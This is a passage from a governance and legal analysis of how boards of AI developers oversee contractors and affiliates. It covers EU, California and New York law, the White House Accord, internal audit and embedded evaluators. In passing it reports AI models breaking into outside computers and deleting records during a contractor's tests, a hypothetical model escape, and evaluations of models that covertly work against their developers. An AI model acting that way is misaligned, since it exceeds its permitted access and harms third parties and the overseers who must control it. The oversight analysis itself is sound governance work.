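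Meta's privacy committee is a useful model for AI oversight. A 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, required Meta to set up the committee with independent directors and have an outside assessor report directly to it. A similar arrangement for AI would let directors hear about a contractor's failure from someone who doesn't report to the manager in charge of that contractor. The directors' independence is limited, though, because Mark Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's votes and can replace them, much as Musk can at SpaceX.

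### OpenAI and Anthropic compared

| | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Anthropic's safety and risk committee | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Model development and deployment at OpenAI and its controlled affiliates | The safety and security of Anthropic's models | Anthropic as a whole, through the directors it appoints |
| Where its information comes from | Mostly the Group's executives, including the papers they give the Group's board | Mostly executives, plus outside reviewers' comments on risk reports | Company briefings, plus outside reviewers whom the Trust approves |
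| Who does the work | Part-time directors, with no public sign of dedicated staff | Two part-time directors | Trustees, with help from outside reviewers |
| What it can stop | Any model release; its power over training and internal tests is less clear | A release, if it can persuade the full board | No release directly, except by refusing approval when a risk report relies heavily on the risks other developers create; it can also replace directors |
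| Its hold over outside firms | Can restrict OpenAI's dealings with them | Can ask the board to restrict Anthropic's dealings with them | Can press the directors it appoints to act |

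## What do AI laws and agreements require of boards?

Most AI safety laws place duties on the developer as a company and let it decide what its directors do. The most detailed instructions about boards are in two voluntary documents, a European code of practice and an accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026. OpenAI's memorandum with California gives a named board committee the power to halt a release. The memorandum is unusual because it is binding, but it applies only to OpenAI.

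### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act regulates "providers", meaning companies that develop a model, or have someone else develop it, and put it on the market under their own name. A developer therefore keeps its duties when it hands part of the work to a contractor. The strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced models, which could cause harm on a very large scale. Providers of these models must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep them secure.

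These duties began on August 2, 2025. The European Commission's powers to demand information, get access to models or order a recall took effect a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Act doesn't specify which directors or executives must do the work.

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice provides much of that detail. The Code is voluntary, but the Commission accepts it as a way to show compliance with the Act, and companies that don't follow it have to show compliance in some other way. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon among the signatories, and lists xAI as having signed only the safety chapter. Euronews (2025) reported that Meta refused to sign but still has to comply with the Act.

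### Four responsibilities, and who may hold them

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) divides responsibility for systemic risk into four parts and describes an arrangement that it presumes to be good enough:

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk | A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or another suitable independent body |
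| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who also run core business such as research or products |
| Support and monitoring | Helping with and checking that work, including risk assessments | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who doesn't run research, products or similar business |
| Assurance | Telling the overseers whether the whole process is adequate | Someone such as the head of internal audit, with an audit team and, where appropriate, outside help |

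Under this arrangement, one person can't both own a risk and monitor it. For example, a head of research who wants a model released can't also be the executive who checks whether the risk assessment was sound. The Code doesn't expressly stop the monitoring executive from also providing assurance, but that executive would then be reporting to the board on the quality of their own work. A company may choose a different arrangement if it suits its structure, but it loses the benefit of the presumption. Smaller companies may give oversight to a single director.

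It would fit the Code poorly if a research vice-president managed a testing contractor and was the only person reporting on it to the board. Under the Code, a second executive should monitor the testing, and someone else should tell the board whether that monitoring works. But the Code doesn't require either of them to report on each contractor, and it sets no timetable for reports to the committee, so a developer could follow the model arrangement exactly without its board ever being told about the contractor.

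The Code also requires directors themselves to oversee whether the people responsible for systemic risk have enough staff, money, computing power and access to information. This requirement arguably covers the oversight committee too, so a committee of part-time directors with no staff would be hard to defend.

### What the Code says about outside firms

The Code covers contractors in more detail than affiliates. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers must have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already found safe or a proper search finds no suitable evaluator. Developers must explain their choice of evaluator to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. That explanation could also help directors of Delaware companies show that the company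 selected the expert with reasonable care.

Contractors who could read or alter an unreleased model's weights must pass background checks. Evaluators must have appropriate security procedures and enough time. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, including design, test runs, debugging and analysis. The testing contractor Irregular usually runs its simulations within 48 to 72 hours. The two figures aren't directly comparable, but a board that sees a three-day test in a launch plan should ask whether the plan leaves time to check the set-up.

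The Code's safeguard for evaluators' independence could get in the way of another safeguard, monitoring test runs for security. Developers may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of outside test runs without the evaluators' express permission, which stops them from learning the questions and training their models to pass. But watching the runs live is one of the best ways to catch a model breaking into someone else's computer. A developer can solve this by getting permission in the contract for security monitoring alone.

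For serious incidents, the developer must send the AI Office a first report within these periods, except in exceptional circumstances:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack by a model;
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

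Each period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, so a contractor that keeps quiet can delay the report for months. Developers must tell outside parties about any direct channel for reporting incidents, which should reduce such delays. None of these deadlines applies to telling the board, so a regulator could receive a report within five days of a break-in while the developer's directors did not know about it.

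### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's *SB 53* (2025) on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Most of its duties apply to "large frontier developers". According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, these are companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

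An affiliate is a company that controls the developer, that the developer controls, or that has the same controlling owner. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* says affiliates may include major investors, but an investor without control shouldn't count. Counting affiliates' revenue makes little difference to a developer that earns billions by itself, but it matters more for a small laboratory with a rich owner. A start-up with $20 million in revenue that has trained a large enough model has only a few duties under SB 53. If a company with $5 billion in revenue buys it, their revenues count together and the start-up can become a large frontier developer, with more duties. The buyer doesn't take on those duties unless it trains such models too.

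California's frontier AI law requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to internal governance, securing unreleased model weights and using third parties to assess catastrophic risks. The law doesn't require a board committee or outside testing. If outside evaluators take part, the company must disclose this in the report it publishes on a new model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

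The most useful provision for directors covers employees' safety reports. A large developer must give employees who work on serious safety risks an anonymous way to report dangers within the company. At least once a quarter, it must share these reports and its responses with its officers and directors. An officer or director accused in a report doesn't receive that report. The board therefore regularly gets information that the responsible executive didn't write, which is more than Delaware law normally requires.

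The provision has two gaps when outside companies are involved. It covers the developer's employees but not a contractor's, so an engineer at the contractor who sees a break-in may have no right to use the reporting channel. And if a subsidiary trains the models, the reports must go to the subsidiary's directors, so the parent's board would have to arrange to receive them too.

SB 53 would also have done little to expose the break-ins during Irregular's tests. Developers must normally report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, but the definition mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, along with some cases in which a model deceives its developer. A model that enters a company's website and deletes records probably falls outside it. The EU's Code is much broader because it lists cyberattacks separately and applies even if no one is hurt.

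### New York, Illinois and the rules for auditors

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish their safety procedures. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will supervise them. The act sets a shorter deadline than SB 53 for reporting a safety incident, 72 hours after the developer determines that one has occurred. This gives a developer with many contractors a practical reason to make them report quickly, since it can't investigate an incident in three days if another firm holds the logs and takes a week to respond.

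Illinois's SB 315 goes further than SB 53 by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. An audit could give directors evidence from someone other than the company's executives. How much directors learn about outside firms will depend on what the auditor examines. If an auditor checks only whether a developer followed its own framework, and the framework doesn't cover contractors' test machines, the developer could pass the audit while those machines are connected to the internet.

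California is now addressing the quality of AI auditors. SB 813 began as a proposal for the state to recognise private bodies that would certify developers' safety practices, and AB 1405 as a proposal to require AI auditors to enrol with the state. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says California's new auditor laws create a validation process. This should make it easier for a board to show that it chose a competent auditor, though even a well-qualified auditor can depend on the executive who hires it.

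### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Each company agreed to have internal controls on its models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee.

According to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the committee must oversee the people who operate the controls and the internal and external auditors, receive reports from all of them, and "ensure any issues identified are remediated". This would give directors at least three sources of information. It also makes them responsible for getting the problems fixed, which a court wouldn't normally expect of directors who had acted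 in good faith.

The Accord has no separate rules for affiliates or contractors, but the companies promised to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", and that promise isn't limited to models running on the companies' own computers. A developer would find it hard to argue that the promise didn't cover a break-in from a contractor's test machine.

The accord leaves many details to the companies. It creates no common auditor and no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Its commitment to an independent committee doesn't specify whom the members must be independent of, or which board the committee belongs to when a company has several. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, for example, belongs to the Foundation's board rather than the Group's.

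The companies agreed on the first deadlines at a meeting with the government on December 3, 2026. They are to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by December 31, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027. They will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by January 31 to review compliance, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

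The order of these dates is a weakness because, if a company has no suitable committee yet, its executives may choose the auditor before the directors who are supposed to rely on the auditor have met. In the Kandi case, the judge faulted the directors for letting managers decide on replacing the outside auditor. Directors can avoid this by approving the choice themselves, even if it means missing the December deadline.

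The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. These meetings could help developers warn each other about a shared contractor, as Anthropic's call to Irregular eventually did. But Crowell & Moring notes that the meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and that plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow development. Lawyers may therefore prefer that competitors say little to each other about their suppliers.

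### What happens on breach

| Instrument | Who has the duty | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The provider | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; the Commission can also restrict or recall a model |
| EU Code of Practice | The company, with tasks for its board and executives | No separate fine, but the company has a harder time showing that it complies with the Act |
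| SB 53 | The developer | A civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | The developer | A civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| White House Accord | The company, which must designate a board committee | No penalty in the Accord |

None of these penalties falls directly on a director for failing to oversee a contractor. Only California's attorney general can seek the civil penalty under SB 53, so a hospital harmed by a model can't use that law to sue the developer's board.

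The sums differ greatly. For a developer with €40 billion in annual turnover, the largest AI Act fine would be €1.2 billion, while $1 million would hardly affect its accounts. Breaking the Accord could still be costly for a company that publicly said it was following it, because customers, investors or regulators might accuse it of misleading them under older laws. Crowell & Moring notes that Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, a bill that includes many of the Accord's principles.

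### How a statute changes directors' exposure

A statute can make directors easier to sue even if it never mentions them. Once a safety practice becomes a legal duty, shareholders can describe a failure to follow it as lawbreaking rather than as a risk that turned out badly, and directors can't defend lawbreaking as a business judgement.

SB 53 is unusual because it turns a company's own promises into legal duties. Suppose a developer's published framework says that staff will check the internet connection before every outside test. In March, the board's safety committee reads that staff skipped the check three times. The directors ask no questions, the tests continue, and in June a model escapes and causes great damage. Without the statute, the directors could say that they had left a technical matter to management. But SB 53 makes it illegal for the company to violate its framework, so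 the directors knew that the company was breaking the law and did nothing. Shareholders would still have to prove bad faith, but their complaint would be much stronger.

The statutes also produce documents that can help shareholders draft a lawsuit. SB 53 adds a published framework, transparency reports and staff complaints that go to the directors each quarter, and shareholders may be able to obtain some of the internal papers. If a staff complaint about a contractor reached the board, the directors can't easily claim in court that nobody warned them.

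Directors who never learned of the skipped checks would probably still win if they had a working system for receiving safety reports, as Boeing's directors did in 2026. A developer can also reduce its exposure by promising less. A framework that says staff will "take appropriate steps" to secure outside tests is much harder to violate than one that specifies a check, but it is less useful to the engineer who has to run the test.

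### Whether paperwork is enough

None of this is likely to change much in lawsuits against directors, because a company can publish a framework, appoint a committee, hire an auditor and show the file to a judge. The Code's four responsibilities and the Accord's committee supply much of what, according to *Marchand*, usually defeats a claim. Adopting them could leave a developer's directors better protected, whether or not its models are any safer.

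But paperwork has failed as a defense in court when it didn't reach the board, as at Blue Bell, or when the directors knew it was unreliable, as at Kandi. An AI developer's board would be in much the same position as Kandi's if its auditor reported that no one was monitoring outside tests and the committee noted the report but did nothing more.

Paperwork also protects the company less than it protects the directors. Shareholders must show that directors acted in bad faith, but under SB 53 California's attorney general needs to show only that the developer failed to comply with its framework. If staff skip a check and falsely report that they did it, the company can owe a penalty while directors who believed the report owe nothing. SB 53 also forbids materially false statements about compliance with the framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. An executive's sign-off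 on a framework that nobody follows may therefore help the directors defend themselves but add a second violation for the company.

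## Who should monitor outside companies besides the responsible executive?

Delaware's courts let a board rely on one executive for information about a contractor. AI laws mostly leave the choice of monitors to the company, although Illinois will require audits from 2028. A board that wants a second source usually has to create one. It can give a committee its own staff, protect a chief risk officer from dismissal, use internal audit, or bring in outside monitors, auditors or evaluators. These people won't help much if they learn about outside companies only from the executive responsible for those companies.

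### An example: two channels to the board

Suppose the responsible executive reports 80% of the serious problems at outside firms to the board, and internal audit catches 70%. The number of problems the board misses then depends on where the auditors get their information.

| Where internal audit gets its information | Problems the board never hears about |
|---|---|
| Its own sources, so its chance of catching a problem doesn't depend on the executive | 6% (0.2 × 0.3) |
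| Partly the same sources as the executive, so it catches only 35% of what the executive misses | 13% (0.2 × 0.65) |
| Only the executive's reports | 20% |

The last figure could easily be higher. If the executive becomes less careful because auditors are supposedly checking, and reports only 70% of problems, the board misses 30%.

Most real arrangements probably resemble the middle row. An auditor who interviews only the contractor staff the executive suggests will miss much of what the executive misses, while one who reads the contractor's test logs is more likely to find something new.

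### A board committee with its own staff

A board's risk committee can ask for any company record, but its part-time members rarely know which ones to request. Two or three investigators working only for the committee could identify them. They could read incident logs, attend an outside test, and call a contractor's engineers if the contract allows it. They would report to the committee's chair, who could then use the evidence to question the responsible executive.

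This arrangement fails if managers control the committee's staff or budget. For example, a chief executive who approves the budget can cut it after an embarrassing report. The full board should therefore set the budget, preferably for two years at a time, and the committee should hire its investigators directly instead of borrowing them from the business. Even then, a small staff may need the company's researchers to interpret logs for them.

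### A chief risk officer whom the chief executive can't dismiss alone

A chief risk officer monitors risk across the whole company without running research or products. The officer usually works with the chief executive day to day but should also report directly to the board's risk committee, including in meetings without other managers. To monitor outside companies, the officer needs the contracts, the incident reports and a list of every firm with access to unreleased models.

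The committee should have to approve the officer's appointment, pay and dismissal. The Federal Trade Commission's 2019 settlement with Facebook offers a precedent, since it allows only the board's privacy committee to remove the company's privacy compliance officers. But protection from dismissal doesn't make an executive independent in every way. A risk officer who owns a lot of company stock still gains from a fast launch. An officer who also approves launches, as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer does when signing risk reports with the chief executive, is partly judging their own decisions.

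The risk officer's post can also be vacant. RMA's *Rising to the risks of a changed industry*, a survey of bank risk officers, notes that one bank had no chief risk officer for an extended period before it failed. One case is weak evidence, but a board should at least name a temporary replacement on the day a risk officer leaves.

*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2010) provides better evidence from the 74 largest listed bank holding companies in the United States. Ellul and Yerramilli collected data by hand on how each bank organised its risk management, and combined it into an index of how strong and independent that risk management was. A bank scored higher if, for example, its chief risk officer was senior and well paid compared with the chief executive.

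Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks that scored high in 2006, just before the financial crisis, held less of the mortgage debt issued without government backing and had a lower risk of large losses in 2007 and 2008. Higher scores also went with lower risk from 2000 to 2008, even after the researchers adjusted for size, profitability, corporate governance, the chief executive's incentives and lasting differences between banks. In a later version of the study, which covers 1995 to 2010, banks with higher scores tended to have less risk of extreme losses and a higher return on assets.

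The study can't prove that strong risk officers made the banks safer, because a bank whose directors become more cautious might appoint a stronger risk officer and cut its risky lending at the same time. Ellul and Yerramilli adjusted for some of this feedback, but without an experiment they couldn't rule it out. Their index also combines several features, so it doesn't show whether protection from dismissal matters more than seniority. The effect would be harder to measure at AI developers, because banks have frequent losses but nobody has decades of data on catastrophes caused by AI contractors. Still, the results give some reason to think that an independent risk officer makes a difference.

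### Internal audit and the "three lines"

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), Schuett argues that developers should have a team that evaluates whether their risk management, controls and governance work. He relies on the Institute of Internal Auditors' Three Lines Model, which he had already applied to AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022). In this model, managers handle the risks in their own work, risk and compliance specialists help and challenge them, and internal auditors check both groups and report their findings to the board.

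At a developer that uses a testing contractor, the research vice-president would choose the contractor and supervise its work. The chief risk officer's team would set rules for outside tests and check that the vice-president follows them. Internal auditors might then pick ten tests from the last quarter, obtain the contractor's network logs, and look for proof that someone checked the internet connection before each one. If they found no proof for three of the tests, they would tell the board's audit committee, even if the vice-president disagreed with the finding.

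*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) considers what an internal audit team should examine beyond individual models, how much technical access it needs, who should staff it and how often it should work. Hiring an outside firm may give the board more independent auditors, but it also lets more people see the company's secrets. Annual audits can come too late. The first known break-in during Irregular's tests happened in January 2026 and the developers learned of it in July, five months before a December audit would have taken place. Each outside test of dangerous abilities probably needs its own check, with auditors sampling those checks every quarter.

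Schuett names three limits of internal audit. It adds friction, senior managers can capture it, and it depends on auditors who can recognise a bad practice. Audit can also fail because managers don't act on its findings. Barings' internal auditors recommended taking the settlement office away from Nick Leeson, but managers hadn't done so when the bank collapsed. An audit committee should therefore keep a list of unresolved findings and hear from the auditors, not the managers, when a deadline passes. Auditors' lack of skill is harder to fix. For example, an accountant can confirm that a check took place without noticing that someone checked the wrong machine.

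### Outside monitors at BP and Facebook

An outside monitor checks a company's compliance and reports directly to its board or a regulator. Companies usually hire one after a disaster or a settlement.

In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. A panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, investigated safety at BP's five American refineries. In January 2007 it recommended that BP's board appoint an independent monitor for at least five years. BP chose Duane Wilson, a retired oil executive who had served on the panel. As BP's "independent expert", he reported to the board on whether the refineries were carrying out the panel's recommendations.

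Wilson still held the post on April 20, 2010, when the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people. BP was in charge of the well, but Transocean owned the rig and Halliburton had done the cement work. Wilson's job covered refineries, not offshore drilling, so the disaster doesn't prove that he did it badly. We also can't be sure that he made the refineries safer, because there was no similar group of BP refineries without a monitor. But the case illustrates the danger of a narrow remit. BP's directors had an independent expert for the business where the last disaster had happened, and didn't appoint one for drilling until 2012. An AI developer could make the same mistake if, after a testing contractor's failure, it hired a monitor for testing contractors but not for data suppliers or cloud partners.

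Facebook's monitor had stronger legal backing. The 2019 settlement followed the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which an outside developer's quiz app collected data on tens of millions of users. Facebook agreed to a $5 billion penalty and a 20-year order that requires an outside assessor to review its privacy programme every two years and report to the board's independent privacy committee every quarter. The assessor must gather and test evidence instead of relying mainly on managers' statements. Facebook pays the assessor, but the Federal Trade Commission must approve the choice and can have the assessor removed.

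In May 2023 the commission accused the company, by then called Meta, of violating the order, and said the assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme. Meta disputed the accusation. Supporters of outside monitors could point out that the assessor found the weaknesses, and sceptics could reply that Meta had them despite the order. The case can't settle the argument without a comparable company that had no assessor. But it does provide tested contract language, and an AI developer's board could adopt the rule on gathering evidence without waiting for a regulator to impose it.

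### Frontier AI auditing

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes regular outside audits of the most advanced developers. It defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims. Auditors would also judge the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards, using "deep, secure access to non-public information". Miles Brundage formerly led OpenAI's policy research and AGI readiness teams and now heads AVERI, an auditing institute launched in January 2026, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

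The audits would cover the whole company, including its use of models internally, its information security and how it makes safety decisions. Auditors might need access to training processes, governance records and staff, depending on how much confidence the audit is meant to provide. Brundage and colleagues describe four "AI Assurance Levels":

- AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice. They recommend it as a starting point for advanced AI in general.
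- AAL-2 gives auditors more confidential information, relies less on the company's own statements and takes a broader view of its risks. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any deception by the company serious enough to affect their conclusions.

Even an AAL-2 audit may therefore miss an executive who deliberately hides a contractor's breach. It would still make hiding the breach harder, because an auditor could compare what the executive wrote with what other employees said.

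Two features are particularly useful to directors. The board would receive the full report even if the public saw only a summary, and each conclusion would state its assumptions and lapse once they stopped being true. For example, if an auditor had approved a developer's outside testing and the developer then changed contractors, the board would know that the approval no longer applied. Directors should still make sure that the auditor's remit names contractors' test machines.

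An auditor paid by a client that can take its business elsewhere may become too agreeable. Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. They also want a supervisory body like the one that inspects the auditors of American public companies. Several of the group work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, organisations that evaluate AI models and would probably gain work from the plan. That is a reason to look carefully at their claims about demand for audits, though their admission that the two highest levels aren't feasible suggests they aren't simply promoting their own services.

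The science of testing AI models is also weak. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, said it was "very difficult" to make test results informative beyond the settings of the test, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). An auditor can more reliably establish whether someone checked a contractor's internet connection than whether a new model will attack a stranger's computer, and a board overseeing outside companies often needs the first kind of answer.

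### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. Embedded evaluators can watch a model during training and talk to the people making decisions, which outsiders who test a finished model can't do.

Anthropic named Accenture, a consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, to lead the work. Both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). But Anthropic will pay for Accenture's evaluations, and the two companies already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports. A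 group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic for survival, but it could still lose a valuable relationship if its findings are unwelcome.

METR is a better candidate. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. It also said evaluators need independence, including having no equity in the company. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require them to remove narrowly defined kinds of information, but METR may object publicly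 to a redaction without revealing what was removed.

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages employees to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague. Customer data, legally privileged documents and the models' architecture remain off limits. The first two exclusions could hide problems at outside companies. Without customer data, METR may not see how a cloud partner's customers misused a model. And if Anthropic's lawyers take over the investigation of a contractor's breach, some of the most useful documents may become privileged. Directors could reduce this gap by asking for a factual account of each incident that is separate from the legal advice.

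Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank can't choose its examiners or ask them to leave. Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights than METR. For example, SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

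### Embedded evaluators at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named four assessors with much narrower assignments.

| Assessor | Assignment | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | It can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
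| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward | The work is narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Assess the quality of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception | It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Monitor training runs and help fix unwanted behaviour | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

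Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI. The other details in the table come mainly from the terms Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He welcomes the programme but says it falls well short of Altman's promise, and he points out that none of the assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. This matters for outside companies because choosing and supervising contractors is a safety practice that testing a model won't reveal.

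Critics have also objected to the limits on conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two assessors seem free to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Those points are fair, but the notification rule would probably deter an engineer who wants to report a vice-president's handling of a contractor.

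OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October could make such engineers more cautious. Two of the researchers believe the company dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), but OpenAI disputes this. Its directors could help by publishing a rule that protects employees from dismissal for speaking in good faith to named evaluators.

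Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* contains the most useful terms for directors. Transluce takes no payment for the six-week pilot, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), so the SSC will learn things that OpenAI keeps from the public. Transluce can also take disputes about access directly to the SSC. OpenAI still approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

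Evaluators may also have too little time. METR and Redwood's investigators had six days on site after the Hugging Face attack, and there was so much evidence that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they considered less reliable than people, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the investigators themselves acknowledged the problem. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". If that count is even roughly correct, a few visitors looking at selected tests could easily miss most of the incidents.

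### Cost, secrecy, delay and blurred responsibility

Large developers can afford these arrangements. Ten investigators at a hypothetical $500,000 a year each would cost $5 million a year, one-fortieth of the $200 million a year that Anthropic expects to average under its Accenture plan. A small start-up might hire an outside auditor for a few weeks a year and have one director read the results. DeepMind Health's reviewers spent about £59,000 in their first year. The board's committee should choose the auditor and approve the fee, so that the responsible executive can't punish the auditor for a bad report.

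Secrecy is a more serious objection. Anthropic and OpenAI have worried that evaluators might take trade secrets to rivals, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and stopping evaluators from working inside two developers at once. The second would reduce leaks, but it could also prevent an evaluator from recognising a contractor's fault that they had already seen at another developer. Having employees watch interviews would be worse, since people rarely criticise their boss in front of a colleague who might repeat it. A company may reasonably limit what evaluators publish, but it has much less reason to limit what they tell directors, who already have a duty to protect its secrets.

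More checks slow decisions, and the delay can be harmful, for example when engineers need to close a security hole. Urgent repairs therefore shouldn't need approval from monitors, who can examine them afterwards. For outside tests, a short check may save time overall. Trying to open a public website from a test machine takes minutes, while Anthropic stopped its external cyber evaluations for weeks after the Irregular break-ins.

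The last objection is that with several monitors, each may assume that another is watching. Something similar happened when neither Anthropic nor Irregular made sure that the test machines were offline. Schuett's answer is to coordinate internal and external checks. In practice, this could mean keeping a single list of outside companies that shows who examined each one and when. Monitors still shouldn't do the executive's job. If a contractor's test machine is online, the research vice-president has to stop the test. The risk officer should make sure it has stopped, and internal audit should later ask why nobody noticed sooner.

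## What should a board require in agreements with outside companies?

An auditor can read a contractor's test logs only if the contractor has agreed to keep them and hand them over. The developer is most likely to get that agreement before it signs the contract, while the contractor still wants the business. A board should therefore decide in advance which relationships it will approve itself and which terms managers may not give up. US banks and nuclear plants have long worked under detailed rules or guidance on such contracts. The AI-specific terms described so far, in the EU's Code of Practice and in Anthropic's 2026 conditions for testers, mainly concern testing.

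### The banking agencies' guidance

The fullest model is the *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships*, which three US bank regulators (the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency) issued in June 2023. It covers any business arrangement between a bank and another entity, including a subsidiary or a joint venture, even if there is no contract or payment. A bank remains as responsible for work it hands to others as for work it does itself.

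The guidance follows each relationship through five stages:

1. Planning: the bank works out why it wants the firm, what could go wrong, and how it would move the work elsewhere.
2. Selection: it examines the firm's finances, key staff, security, incident reporting and subcontractors. Having worked with the firm before is not enough.
3. Contract: it negotiates the rights it will need later, such as audits and notice of security breaches.
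4. Monitoring: it reads the firm's reports, visits it, and sometimes tests the firm's controls directly.
5. Exit: it moves the work, recovers or destroys its data, and closes the connections between the two companies' systems.

Directors should know about contracts for higher-risk activities, and may approve them or delegate approval. Managers report to the board periodically and tell it about significant problems. The bank also arranges independent reviews, in which reviewers check for conflicts of interest in how the bank chose or oversees a firm. At an AI developer, reviewers might find that the executive who hired a testing contractor owns shares in it.

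### The proposed replacement

On September 11, 2026, the three agencies and the credit union regulator proposed to replace this guidance. They think it became a checklist that led banks to watch low-risk suppliers too closely and avoid newer firms, according to the National Law Review's *Banking Agencies Propose to Replace the 2023 Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The 2023 guidance stays in effect until they adopt a final version. The agencies have extended the comment period to December 16, according to Newsroom America's *OCC and Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Guidance* (2026).

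Under banking agencies' proposed guidance on third-party risk management, a relationship would need extra oversight only if a failure could cause serious harm and was reasonably likely. The guidance would not set a standard list of contract terms. Banks could oversee subcontractors through the main supplier, and could treat affiliates that follow the group's risk rules as lower-risk. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) notes that banks would still be liable for what outside firms do when performing regulated banking work.

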